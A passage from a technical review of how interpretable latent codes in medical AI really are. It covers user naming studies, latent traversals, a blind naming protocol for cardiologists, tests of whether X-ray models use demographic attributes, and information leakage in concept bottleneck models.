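Ten computer science students did the task while thinking aloud. Each tried three models of the handwritten digits and could type a label next to each slider. Five used five-dimension codes and the other five used ten-dimension codes.

With the five-dimension autoencoder, no slider received more than one label. The partly labeled model did much better, but people agreed on some of its sliders more than others. Four people described its digit control as the number, digit or class. For one of its other sliders, all five answers referred to rotation or skew. Another got four answers with little in common: "up", "Widthish", "paint white" and "rotate cw, change focus".

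The third model, one of the two disentangling methods, had a slider that people labeled "ccw" (counterclockwise), "6-7" and "7-6?". The last two labels describe what happened to particular digits. A slider that turns a 6 into a 7 might do something different to a 3, so people can't use these labels to predict how the slider will change a new image.

Every participant commented on being able to choose the digit in the partly labeled model. They could do this because the developers had supplied digit labels, and a hospital may not be able to do the same for its own data. Still, eight of the ten participants found the model's remaining sliders at least partly understandable.

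People felt they understood the model less well when it had more dimensions. On a five-point scale, the students' agreement that they understood many of the dimensions averaged 3.6 with the five-dimension version and 2.4 with the ten-dimension one, though the size of the drop is uncertain because each group had only five people. In the larger online experiment, the share of questions solved only fell from 0.73 to 0.71. People could apparently use ten sliders about as well as five while feeling much less sure what the sliders meant. That may be fine for someone editing pictures, but a doctor who has to explain a risk score needs to know what the dimensions behind it mean.

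### Guessing from example pictures

Ross and colleagues compared their task with a more common kind of test, in which the participant sees one item and guesses whether its value on a hidden dimension is low, medium or high. The screen also shows example items sorted by their value on that dimension. Random guessing gets a third of the answers right.

On the line-and-wave data, people got 81% right with the plain autoencoder and only 65% with the true factors. Taken at face value, these scores would make the entangled autoencoder more readable than the true factors.

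The interviews suggest the test was flawed because some users could answer by matching pictures without understanding the dimensions. One user first formed hypotheses about what the dimensions meant, then found them irrelevant to choosing an answer. Another described the method as "blind trust" in "visual matching". The autoencoder's examples sometimes varied so little within the high or low group that anyone could match them. Some of the true factors, meanwhile, were hard to judge from still pictures. A wave with its phase near zero looks the same as one shifted by almost a full cycle, and a change in frequency can't be seen if the wave is almost flat.

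The reversal is only weak evidence that such tests favor entangled codes. It did not pass the study's strict threshold for significance, and on the white shapes the true factors scored higher on the same test, 75% to 61%. The safer conclusion is that the test can't reliably separate a readable code from an unreadable one. People's own ratings didn't separate them either, since on the line-and-wave data their average agreement that a dimension made sense was 3.73 out of 5 for both models.

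### Latent traversals as evidence

A latent traversal is a row of decoder outputs in which one dimension changes and the others stay fixed. The Utrecht team's plots of the average heartbeat are traversals, and many papers offer traversals as evidence that a code is interpretable. Ross and colleagues ran a version of the guessing test with traversals in place of sorted examples, and it also failed to separate the models clearly. A reader who finds a traversal convincing is relying on much the same evidence as those participants had.

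One problem is that a traversal starts from one particular item, and the same dimension can affect another item differently. The amplitude slider greatly changes a fast wave, but at very low frequencies its effect is easy to mistake for a change of slope. A factor that widens the main spike of an average heartbeat could do something else to the heartbeat of a patient with a conduction fault. The layout also affects what people see. When the pictures ran from left to right, participants struggled to recognize a dimension that also moved the shape from left to right, but they recognized vertical movement almost perfectly.

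A traversal also reverses the naming game, in which the person changes a factor in the world and watches the code. Because a traversal changes the code and shows what the decoder draws, it can miss things that the encoder responds to but the decoder barely draws. For example, the encoder may respond to faint electrical noise from one brand of ECG machine. The traversal would then appear to change only spike width, even though two patients with identical hearts could get different values on that dimension because of their machines.

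Researchers may also describe what traversals show for only some of the dimensions. Julian, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-omic analysis of deep learning-derived phenotypes*, compressed retinal images into 256 numbers. For numbers associated with cardiovascular disease, they used traversals and heatmaps to point to structures such as blood vessels and the optic nerve head. Focusing on those numbers is reasonable in a study of biological associations, but it doesn't show how readable the others are.

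Some papers name their latent dimensions without testing the names on readers. *Deep Generative Model of Macrophage Immune Response for Hepato-intestinal Tumor Therapy Optimization* states that there is "no ambiguity" about what its latent dimensions represent. Its evidence is correlations, such as 0.72 between one dimension and a score for a type of immune cell, and 0.82 between another and the number of T cells in the tumor. But a dimension that mixed two independent factors equally would also have a correlation of about 0.72 with each of them.

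In *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles*, the two authors labeled the traversals of a face model themselves, using 15 faces for each dimension. They agreed on names for 14 of the 24 dimensions. Two more got a name from only one of them, and eight got no consistent name. Reporting the failures gives a more honest picture than showing a few chosen traversals. But two people who know the project well may agree more readily than strangers would.

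Agreement among outsiders can be much lower. In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) showed 300 people traversals of 11 dimensions from a β-VAE trained on faces. For each dimension, participants chose a label from 17 options, including "none of the above". On average, 32.1% of participants picked the most popular label, compared with 11.8% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 70.5% for the clearest dimension to 10.9%, which is no better than guessing.

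The paper treats this as validation that people can interpret the dimensions. The average is well above chance, so the dimensions do mean something to people, but about two-thirds of participants didn't choose the most popular label. Some of the disagreement was between similar labels, such as hair length and hair density, and might not matter much. For other dimensions, the votes split between gender and hair length, or between age and hair density. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would treat a dimension named "gender" very differently from one named "hair length".

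People seem to disagree about what a dimension means when it mixes two kinds of information. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), people judged whether each of 1,059 dimensions reflected what an object is, how it looks, both or neither. Their majority answers were least stable for the dimensions that reflected both. Among the people who got these dimensions wrong, 44% chose one of the two partial answers and 42% chose the other. So two experts can give the same dimension different names that are each sensible but incomplete, and publishing only the more popular name would hide that the dimension reflects both.

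### Professionals, larger codes and real decisions

The slider study tested online workers and students on shapes, curves and digits. It did not test doctors or loan officers, and the answers had no real consequences. The results on digits don't show whether a cardiologist would see a pattern in a heartbeat that a student would miss, or would read a familiar diagnosis into a vague change.

Testing also has a gap for larger codes. Ross and colleagues suspect that unless only a few dimensions matter at a time, a code with 100 dimensions may be unreadable in principle, because nobody can keep that many meanings in mind. For *GANSlider* (2022), 138 people controlled image generators with one to ten sliders, some of which showed previews of the result. Even within that range, the task could become challenging. The ECG codes described earlier use 21 to 80 dimensions, and the retinal code has 256.

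One way to cope is to show people fewer dimensions. In *Interactive Visual Exploration of Latent Spaces for Explainable AI*, Metta, Cappuccio and Rinzivillo describe a similar matching game for medical images, such as pictures of blood cells. For larger codes, their software ranks the dimensions by how much each one changes the picture and shows only the top ones. This keeps the screen manageable, but the hidden dimensions can still matter even if they barely change the picture, as the genetic associations in the UK Biobank heartbeats suggested. Metta and colleagues argue that the tool could help clinicians, but note that it still has to be studied with medical professionals.

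The slider task also needs a decoder. Without one, people can only compare real inputs with high and low values. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) uses this kind of test on language model features. People look for an intruder, an example that does not activate the feature, among examples that do, and they don't have to name the feature. On 40 features, two human labelers' accuracy scores had a correlation of 0.87, so the test gives fairly consistent results. But it shows only that the examples have something visible in common, and people could succeed by matching, as they did in the guessing test.

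### A blind naming protocol

A hospital or developer can combine the better parts of these studies. The steps below use a heartbeat code as the example.

1. **Recruit the people who will read the names.** Use at least five cardiologists who did not work on the model. If patients will see the names too, test patients separately.

2. **Add a code that should fail.** Rotate the code at random, so that each new dimension mixes many of the original ones, and have the decoder undo the rotation before drawing. Shuffle the new dimensions in with the real ones without telling the participants. If they do equally well on both, either the original code is no more readable than a random mixture or the test can't tell the difference.

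3. **Collect names independently.** Each cardiologist moves one slider at a time on several patients' heartbeats, including unusual ones, and writes a name or "no clear meaning". They should not see the developers' name or each other's answers. Afterward, they can rate a list of candidate names that includes the developers' name and some deliberately wrong ones, without knowing where each name came from.

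4. **Score the agreement.** Someone who doesn't know which code each dimension came from groups the synonyms. Krippendorff's alpha then compares the disagreement observed, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

According to *Topic Modelling* (2024), alpha measures agreement for any number of raters and categories. A score of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no agreement beyond chance. If pairs of cardiologists disagree 20% of the time and chance would produce 70% disagreement, alpha is about 0.71. The report should also list the agreement for each dimension, since a few clear dimensions can raise the overall score.

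5. **Test predictions on new patients.** Show a new heartbeat and the dimension's agreed name, and ask which of four altered heartbeats would result from raising that dimension. The three wrong options come from changing other dimensions, so guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. Keep the earlier examples off the screen, so that participants can't simply match pictures. A second group gets only the dimension's number. If 70% of answers are right with the name and 60% without it, the name adds just 10 percentage points.

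6. **Test the encoder too.** Show pairs of real recordings and ask which has the higher value on the named dimension. Include pairs from different hospitals and machines. Poor results here, after good results in step 5, suggest that the encoder responds to something the decoder's pictures don't show.

A test should measure prediction as well as agreement, because five cardiologists can all give the name "age" to a dimension that blends age with blood pressure. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) reports a small study that measured both. Fourteen people looked at visualizations of concepts from a model that classifies movie reviews and tried to predict the model's output. Their agreement with each other, beyond chance, was 0.864 with the new method and 0.59 with an older one. Sorting movie reviews is much easier than reading heartbeats, so a clinical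 code may well score lower.

The developer should set the passing scores in advance and publish the results for every dimension. Any dimension that fails should keep a numbered label, such as "Factor 10", so that doctors know its meaning is unclear. If it were labeled "age", they would have no reason to question it.

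## Checking whether a decision used the factor that was named

Cardiologists may agree that one dimension of a heartbeat's compressed code represents age, and may correctly predict how changing it alters the trace, even though the model that computes the risk score gives that dimension no weight. The explanation "high risk because of age" would then be easy to understand but unfaithful, because the score did not depend on the dimension it refers to.

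### A factor that the code contains and the decision ignores

Take the earlier two-dimensional code of age ($a$) and heart size ($h$), but give the two a correlation of 0.8, since older patients tend to have larger hearts. The decision rule is

$$\text{risk} = 1 \cdot h + 0 \cdot a$$

A patient with $a = 2$ and $h = 2$ gets a score of 2. A patient of the same age with $h = 0.5$ scores 0.5, and a much younger patient with $a = 0.5$ and $h = 2$ scores 2. A doctor who sees only the first patient's two values could easily attribute the score to age by mistake.

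Now let the outcome to be predicted be a larger-than-average heart, which this rule identifies perfectly. An auditor who wants to know whether the rule uses age could run four tests, from weakest to strongest:

| Test | Result | What the auditor would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Probe the code for above-average age | AUROC of 1.0 | The code contains age, which is correct |
| Subtract everything in the code that age predicts linearly | The rule's AUROC falls from 1.0 to 0.78 | The rule relies on age, which is wrong |
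| Set $a$ to its average | No patient's score changes | The rule gives age no weight, which is correct |
| Use a recording of the same patient when older | The score rises by 0.8 per unit of age, if aging enlarges the heart at that rate | Age affects the score through heart size |

Deleting the age dimension would not hide patients' ages either, because a probe given only heart size would still separate older from younger patients with an AUROC of 0.88.

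### Probing the code

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, froze a network trained to detect disease and trained a new final layer, or probe, to predict patients' self-reported race. On CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, the probe's AUROC was 0.78–0.80, depending on the racial group. The same test gave 0.77–0.79 for a network trained only on everyday photographs and 0.67–0.75 for one with random weights. Neither of those two networks had learned anything about diagnosis, so a high probe score can't show that a diagnostic network uses race.

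They compare this kind of probe to a medical test that catches every true case but has an unknown rate of false alarms. The comparison slightly overrates linear probes, which can miss information that a non-linear decision model could use, as happened with sex in the Boston ECG code. Still, an operator can't replace the probe by looking at the images. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a linear probe on a chest X-ray model recovered demographic information better than three experienced radiologists did from the same 480 images.

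### Removing the linear trace of a factor

A removal test measures how much worse a classifier performs after an engineer removes the factor from the embedding. For each number in the embedding, the engineer fits a straight line that predicts it from the factor, then subtracts the prediction. If the classifier does worse on what remains, it seems to have relied on the factor.

In the example above, this check gave the wrong answer because subtracting what age predicts also removes 64% of the variation in heart size. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, analyzed a related method that uses a probe to find the direction to remove. They proved that the probe may give weight to correlated features even when the factor's own features would identify it perfectly. In their illustration, a classifier predicts people's profession from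 one feature and ignores another that reflects gender. Removing the direction found by the gender probe mixes the two features, so the classifier becomes less accurate and its predictions start to depend on gender. An auditor who took the lost accuracy as evidence that the classifier had used gender would be wrong, because the original classifier ignored the gender feature.

A small loss is also ambiguous, because non-linear traces of the factor may remain or other features may carry the same information. Many studies also retrain the classifier after removing the factor, so their results show whether a classifier can do without the factor, not whether the original classifier used it.

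### Setting a latent value

Setting one latent value while keeping the decision model unchanged avoids this confusion. It can also provide evidence about whether the decision for a single patient used the named factor, which an average loss of accuracy can't.

However, the altered code may fall outside the range of the training data. In the example, patients with $h = 2$ have an average $a$ of 1.6, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Setting $a$ to −2 for one of them puts it six standard deviations below that average. The simple rule above works the same way there, but a neural network's output could be almost anything because no training example constrained it.

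*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric proof that this problem is hard to avoid. Suppose a network's natural internal states for one class fill a disc of radius $r$ around a center. An engineer combines the first coordinate of a state at the right edge, $(r, 0)$, with the second coordinate of a state at the top, $(0, r)$. The result, $(r, r)$, lies $r\sqrt{2}$ from the center, outside the disc. With enough swaps, the same thing happens for any shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes. In such a box, each coordinate can vary independently of the others, which is the condition Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer needed for their proof about recovering factors.

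Grant and colleagues found such shifts with three widely used methods, but they stress that a shift doesn't make a result wrong. It is harmless if the later layers produce the same output anyway. But if the unnatural state activates a pathway that real inputs never activate, the output may change exactly as the engineer predicted, for a reason that plays no part in real decisions. A test can also understate how much a value mattered. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) mentions self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for the value that was removed.

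A safer version of the test takes the replacement value from a real patient whose other values are similar. In the example, that means swapping in the age of someone with about the same heart size. If two factors are highly correlated, few patients will be similar on one but different on the other, and the data may not show which factor the model uses.

### Changing the input

Setting a latent value bypasses the encoder, so testing the whole system requires changing the image or recording itself. Ideally, the new input would differ from the original only in the named factor. No such pair of X-rays exists for race, and a computer-generated substitute may change other things or look unlike anything in the training data.

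Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, rotated, sheared, shrank and warped chest X-rays to make demographic attributes harder to recognize. The AUROC for identifying Black patients fell from 0.954 to 0.826, but the AUROC for identifying sex fell only from 0.992 to 0.986. When they trained diagnostic networks on the distorted images, the disparities in error rates between groups shrank by about 5% for race, 14% for age and 22% for sex.

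Sex had the largest relative improvement even though the distortion barely hid it, so hiding the attribute probably doesn't fully explain the improvement. It was small in absolute terms, from 0.027 to 0.021, with wide margins of uncertainty.

Changing the input, even perfectly, would measure a factor's total effect, including any effect through other factors. Whether that is the right quantity depends on the question. A doctor explaining the score in the example should talk about heart size, while an auditor checking whether older patients get higher scores needs to know about the 0.8.

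### Networks that encode more tend to have larger gaps

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides the largest set of evidence linking the encoding of a patient attribute to unfair errors. The team trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of X-rays from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The networks differed in the diagnosis they predicted, the patient attribute studied, the training method and its settings. For each network, the team measured how well a linear probe could read the attribute and how much error rates differed between groups. They focused on errors that leave ill patients untreated, such as missing a disease or labeling an ill patient's X-ray "no finding".

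These gaps reached 30% between adults under 40 and those over 80. Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly generally had larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.71 for race and effusion (fluid around the lungs), and 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). These correlations are consistent with the networks using demographic information as a shortcut, but they might also arise because some training settings increase both encoding and unfairness.

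Several training methods narrowed the gaps on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of X-rays from Boston, with little loss of accuracy, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to X-rays from other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. In five of 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, networks that were fairer on the Boston images tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, the relationship was positive but weak.

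The team also gives an opposite example, a network trained on Stanford X-rays that had almost no gap between women and men on Stanford images. On the Boston images, the rate at which it labeled ill patients healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

A developer who can't test networks at the new hospital still has to choose one. Among networks with similar accuracy, picking the one that encoded the least about the attribute led to smaller gaps at new sites than picking the one with the smallest gap at the original site. This is a good reason to measure how much a network encodes about an attribute, even though encoding it doesn't prove that the network uses it.

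### Attributes that are easy to read and barely needed

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied the removal test to embeddings of 230,697 MIMIC-CXR images from 60,518 patients. The embeddings came from six pretrained models, none of which had trained on these images. For each of 24 patient attributes and 10 X-ray findings, they removed the attribute's linear trace from the embeddings, retrained a linear classifier to detect the finding, and measured the loss in AUROC.

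| Attribute | AUROC of a linear probe for the attribute | Average AUROC lost after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.775 | 0.015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to read but among the least needed. The loss in AUROC depended much more on how closely an attribute was associated with the finding among these patients than on how easily it could be read. Kim and colleagues measured this association with the odds ratio, which compares the odds of a finding in patients with and without the attribute. The strength of the association accounted for 51% of the variation in AUROC loss, and adding the strength of encoding raised that by less than one percentage point.

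This does not show that the classifiers first recognized heart failure and then used it. Heart failure can enlarge the heart and cause fluid to build up in the lungs, and the classifiers had to detect both findings. Subtracting everything that heart failure predicts therefore subtracts part of those findings too, just as removing age damaged the information about heart size in the example. For this reason, Kim and colleagues describe their measure as an association.

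They then removed heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together. AUROC for the findings fell by 0.026, but the average difference in AUROC between sexes and between age groups changed by at most 0.0003. The test could have detected an average change of about 0.002. Removing race reduced the gap between racial groups only from 0.071 to 0.070, and removing the two heart conditions widened it to 0.079.

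Chance variation in the smaller groups inflates the racial gap, because the gap is the difference between the best and worst of four groups for each model and finding. The groups' average AUROCs were much closer together, ranging from 0.752 to 0.767. No group consistently had a much lower AUROC, which may partly explain why there was so little for removing race to correct.

### How far the removal results reach

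Kim and colleagues removed only linear traces of sex and race from the embeddings. A small non-linear network could still recover sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91. The AUROC for race was higher than that of the linear probes before the removal. A hospital that puts a non-linear classifier on top of these embeddings can't assume that the classifier ignores sex and race.

They also tried a non-linear removal method on five of the attributes. Sex and race still had the smallest effects, about a fifth of the effect of heart failure, so the ranking looks fairly reliable. However, the near-zero figures for sex and race apply only to linear use.

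All the main results come from one hospital, where many of the patients were in intensive care or the emergency department. Staff took about 60% of the images with portable machines. A limited check on Stanford images gave a similar result for race, but those records lack the diagnosis codes needed to check heart failure and the other illnesses. The pretrained models were also frozen, whereas developers often fine-tune the whole network for a diagnosis, which could change both the information it encodes and the information it uses.

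### Where the two studies conflict

Results conflict on whether removing demographic information narrows the gaps between groups. Yang and colleagues got the smallest average gaps at new sites by training the network to hide the attribute. Kim and colleagues saw no overall improvement from removing attributes. Differences between patients are unlikely to explain this, because both teams worked mainly with MIMIC-CXR. The removal methods differ more. Yang's method changes the whole network and can suppress non-linear traces of the attribute, while Kim's team subtracted linear traces from finished embeddings.

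The findings about encoding are compatible because Yang's team compared many networks on the same attribute, while Kim's compared many attributes within the same models. Networks that encode more about age can have larger gaps between age groups, even if sex is easier to read from a model than heart failure is and matters less to the diagnosis.

The teams also measured gaps differently. AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients within a group, so adding 0.1 to every Black patient's score would leave the AUROC for Black patients unchanged. With one threshold for everyone, though, it would change which of them get a positive result. Glocker and colleagues found this pattern on MIMIC-CXR. AUROC for "no finding" was 0.85 for both Black and White patients, but among patients who had a finding, the network labeled 25% of Black patients as healthy, compared with 19% of White patients. In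 Kim's study, the removal test tracked the AUROC gaps, which were 0.05–0.07, while some differences in error rates by age and race were 0.14–0.17.

Askari and Golnari (2026) give some evidence in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* that this choice matters. They removed the linear traces of sex, race and age from frozen embeddings of CheXpert images, then compared how often classifiers labeled ill patients healthy. With embeddings from BiomedCLIP, which Kim's team also used, the error rate for patients under 40 was 16.7 percentage points higher than for the largest age group before the removal and 5.4 points higher after it. With another model, RAD-DINO, the gap shrank from 13.6 to 10.1 points, although a non-linear probe could still identify patients' sex almost perfectly.

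So linear removal can narrow a gap in error rates. But Askari and Golnari used non-linear classifiers and images from a different hospital, and their estimates rest on three training runs, so the choice of measure may not be the main reason for the different result. As a side effect of the removal, BiomedCLIP's error rate for patients aged 80 and over went from 2.7 points below the largest age group's to 3.5 points above it. Measuring both kinds of gap before and after removal, in the same models and patients, would do much to settle whether the choice of measure explains the different result.

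Brown, Tomasev and colleagues tested the link between encoding and unfairness more directly in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023). They trained 125 versions of a network that detects effusion, making some encode age more strongly than others, and checked whether this changed fairness. They repeated this with training sets in which age and effusion were more or less correlated.

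Among networks from which a probe could predict age to within about nine years, those trained on balanced data had an average performance disparity of 1.6% per decade of age, compared with 47% for those trained on data in which age and effusion were strongly correlated. A skin-disease classifier encoded age and missed acne more often in older patients, but changing how strongly it encoded age had no significant effect on the unfairness. Yang's correlations could therefore reflect real shortcuts in some settings, but encoding is not always a reliable sign of them.

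### Reporting three separate figures

An audit should report encoding, use and subgroup error separately for each attribute of concern. For race in Kim's study, the probe result was 0.83, the loss after removal was 0.0015, and the average AUROC gap across nine models was 0.069. The probe result alone would suggest that the classifiers rely heavily on race. A hospital that saw only the removal result might decide not to check how well the classifiers perform for each group.

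Each figure needs some detail to be interpretable:

- For encoding, give the results of a linear and a non-linear probe, along with the result for an untrained network.
- For use, state whether the engineer removed the attribute or set a latent value, whether anyone retrained the classifier afterward, and whether the altered codes resemble those of real patients.
- For subgroup error, give each group's rates of missed cases and false alarms at the threshold the hospital will use, with the number of patients and the margin of uncertainty.

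The error rates should come from the hospital's own patients, since Yang's team found that a model that is fair at one site may not be fair at another. Recomputing them on a test set in which the groups have similar ages and disease rates also helps. When Glocker's team did this for "no finding" on MIMIC-CXR, the gap between Black and White patients fell from 6 percentage points to 1. On CheXpert, their network was still worse at detecting effusion in Black patients after the adjustment. The report should also include the unadjusted rates, because they describe the errors patients will experience.

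If error is high for a subgroup but the model's measured use of the attribute is low, the hospital should look for other causes before removing the attribute. The diagnoses in the training data may be less accurate for that group, the group may have too few examples, or the disease may look different in its members. If measured use is high but error rates are similar across groups, the model may be using a sound medical association, such as the one between heart failure and fluid in the lungs.

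All three figures describe groups, so they can't justify an explanation given to one patient. Before telling a patient that a factor raised their score, the hospital should replace that factor in the patient's own code with a value from similar patients and check that the score falls.

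## Concept bottleneck models and information hidden behind concept labels

It normally takes an engineer to replace one factor in a latent code and check whether the score changes, but a concept bottleneck model lets the user do this. The model first predicts values for concepts that people named in advance, such as "bone spur", and then computes its decision from those values alone. If a radiologist sees that a reported bone spur is an artifact, they can change the value and get a new decision.

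A concept value can carry information that its name doesn't describe, which researchers call leakage. This can happen even though the design seems to guarantee both that people can read the factors and that the decision uses them. When it does, correcting the value can make the decision worse.

### How the design works

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned ordinary neural networks into models of this kind. One part, $g$, predicts the concepts from the input, and a second part, $f$, predicts the answer from the concepts:

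$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

The training data need a label for every concept as well as for the answer. The team used 36,369 knee X-rays, on which radiologists had graded ten concepts and the severity of arthritis, and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labeled with 112 attributes such as wing color.

They trained the two parts in three ways. In independent training, $f$ learns from the true concept values and meets the predicted ones only when the model is in use. In sequential training, $g$ learns first and $f$ then learns from its predictions. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimizing

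$$\text{error in the answer} + \lambda \times \text{error in the concepts}$$

A small λ lets the concept values drift away from their names whenever that improves the answer.

| Training | Error in arthritis grade (scale of 0–3) | Bird species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

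For knees, the concepts cost no accuracy. For birds, they cost between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points, and joint training cost the least.

Koh and colleagues then simulated an expert's corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, as expected, because its second part had learned from true concept values. No radiologist took part, so the test doesn't show which concepts a busy doctor would correct or how often the doctor would be wrong.

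One joint model did slightly worse after the corrections. The team had trained it with λ = 0.01, so its concept values matched their names less closely.

### How a concept value leaks

The second part of the model often receives a probability for each concept (a soft value) instead of a yes or no (a hard value). Concept accuracy usually depends only on whether the probability is above 0.5. Both 0.73 and 0.95 count as "yes", so the model can learn to use the difference between them to carry other information about the answer.

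*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy images, using concepts such as tumor grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts, so the model may learn to encode that information in the tumor grade.

Suppose that patients need chemotherapy only if their cancer has spread, and that the images contain some trace of whether it has. The model's only concept is "high-grade tumor", and it recommends chemotherapy when the concept's value is above 0.75.

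| True grade | Cancer has spread | Patients | Value for "high grade" | Chemotherapy? | After correcting the grade to 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | 50 | 0.10 | No | No |
| Low | Yes | 5 | 0.80 | Yes | No (wrong) |
| High | No | 20 | 0.73 | No | Yes (wrong) |
| High | Yes | 25 | 0.95 | Yes | Yes |

Before any corrections, the grade is right for 95 of the 100 patients and every recommendation is right. Then a pathologist notices that a low-grade tumor has a value of 0.80 and sets it to 0. The grade is now correct, but the patient no longer gets the chemotherapy they need. If the pathologist sets every grade to its true value, 25 of the 100 recommendations are wrong.

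The explanation "chemotherapy because the tumor is high-grade" was unfaithful even before anyone changed the values. It sounds reasonable, but the difference between 0.95 and 0.73 came from the spread of the cancer.

Concepts can leak information even when they are irrelevant to the task. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) discusses a model that uses two concepts, "4" and "5", to predict whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, on data that contain no 4s or 5s. The true concept values are always "no", so they can't help with the prediction. The paper suggests that if soft values still predict the answer better than hard ones, the developer may have chosen the wrong concepts.

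### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure how much more a reported concept value reveals about the answer than the true concept does:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

CTL stands for concepts-task leakage. $I$ is again the information one quantity carries about another, $\hat{c}_i$ is the reported value, $c_i$ is the true value, and $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the answer $y$. In the invented example, the true grade removes 22% of the uncertainty about who needs chemotherapy and the reported value removes all of it, so the score is 0.78. A companion score measures how much more information the reported concepts carry about one another than the true concepts do.

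Ordinary accuracy scores can miss severe leakage. On images of colored 3D shapes, the team compared two models that differed only in λ and both scored 100% on the concepts and the final task. When the team replaced every concept with its true value, the model with λ = 0.1 still got everything right, while the model with λ = 0.01 was right only about a third of the time. In two similar pairs on other artificial data, one model in each pair lost no accuracy, while its counterpart lost 14 percentage points in the first pair and 30 in the second.

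Across eight datasets, the CTL score's correlation with the accuracy lost after full correction ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. For an older leakage score, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. Both correlations were weakest on photographs of skin lesions, the only medical data in the study, so a hospital shouldn't rely on the CTL score alone.

The measure of lost accuracy can also miss harm from correction, because it compares the corrected model only with a decision rule trained on true concepts. In the chemotherapy example, no rule based on grade alone can be right for more than 75 patients, so the measured loss would be zero even though correction made 25 correct recommendations wrong. A hospital should also compare the corrected model with the uncorrected one.

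The study found that a low λ increases leakage. Removing concepts that the task needs increased it in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a decision step too simple for the task increased it in seven of nine. The last result is a problem because developers often choose a simple weighted sum so that people can read the weights. If the real rule is more complicated, training may encode the missing part in the concept values, and the weights then apply to values that no longer mean what their names suggest.

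### The argument that there was never a bottleneck

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that leakage follows from the training objective, which requires each value to predict its concept but doesn't stop the value from encoding other information. In principle, a single concept's value could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective.

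Their remedy adds a penalty for information that the true concept doesn't account for:

$$\gamma \sum_j D_{KL}\big(p(z_j|x)\,\|\,q(z_j|c_j)\big)$$

This works like the information penalty in a VAE, except that it pulls each concept's value $z_j$ toward one bell curve if the concept is present and another if it is absent. Added noise helps mask smaller differences, such as the one between 0.73 and 0.95. The weight γ sets how strict the limit is.

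To measure leakage, the team left some known attributes out of the concept list. They then checked how much the model's internal values reduced uncertainty about these attributes, beyond what the listed concepts could explain. The table shows results for naming an object's shape in images of a robot arm and for naming bird species.

| Model | Robot arm: leaked | Robot arm: accuracy | Birds: leaked | Birds: accuracy |
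|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 35.0% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Weak limit | 10.7% | 92.7% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Medium limit | 6.7% | 46.0% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| Strong limit | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

In the robot arm images, the listed concepts contain very little information about the object's shape. The ordinary model was still almost always right, so most of its accuracy must have come from leakage. Almudévar and colleagues say the drop to 24.9% shouldn't count against their method, because it shows how little accuracy the named concepts could support. That's fair, but a model that is wrong three times out of four isn't useful, so the sensible response is to find better concepts.

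The limit worked less well on everyday photographs. In a collection with ten categories of objects and animals, even the strongest setting reduced leakage only from 18.5% to 17.6%, while accuracy fell from 73.8% to 70.5%.

### What other remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to pass only hard values to the decision step. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) compares soft and hard versions of the same models. Hard values lowered accuracy from 67.5% to 67.3% on birds, from 69.6% to 68.8% on photographs in ten categories, and from 39.3% to 38.0% on photographs in 100 categories.

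Rounding doesn't necessarily remove all the leakage. In the chemotherapy example, rounding the values and recommending chemotherapy for every "yes" gives 80 correct recommendations, five more than the true grades allow. The five wrongly graded tumors all belong to patients whose cancer has spread, so the grading errors carry information. Independent training doesn't reward such errors, because the part that predicts concepts is never trained on the answers. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that this lowers performance, since the two parts can't adapt to each other.

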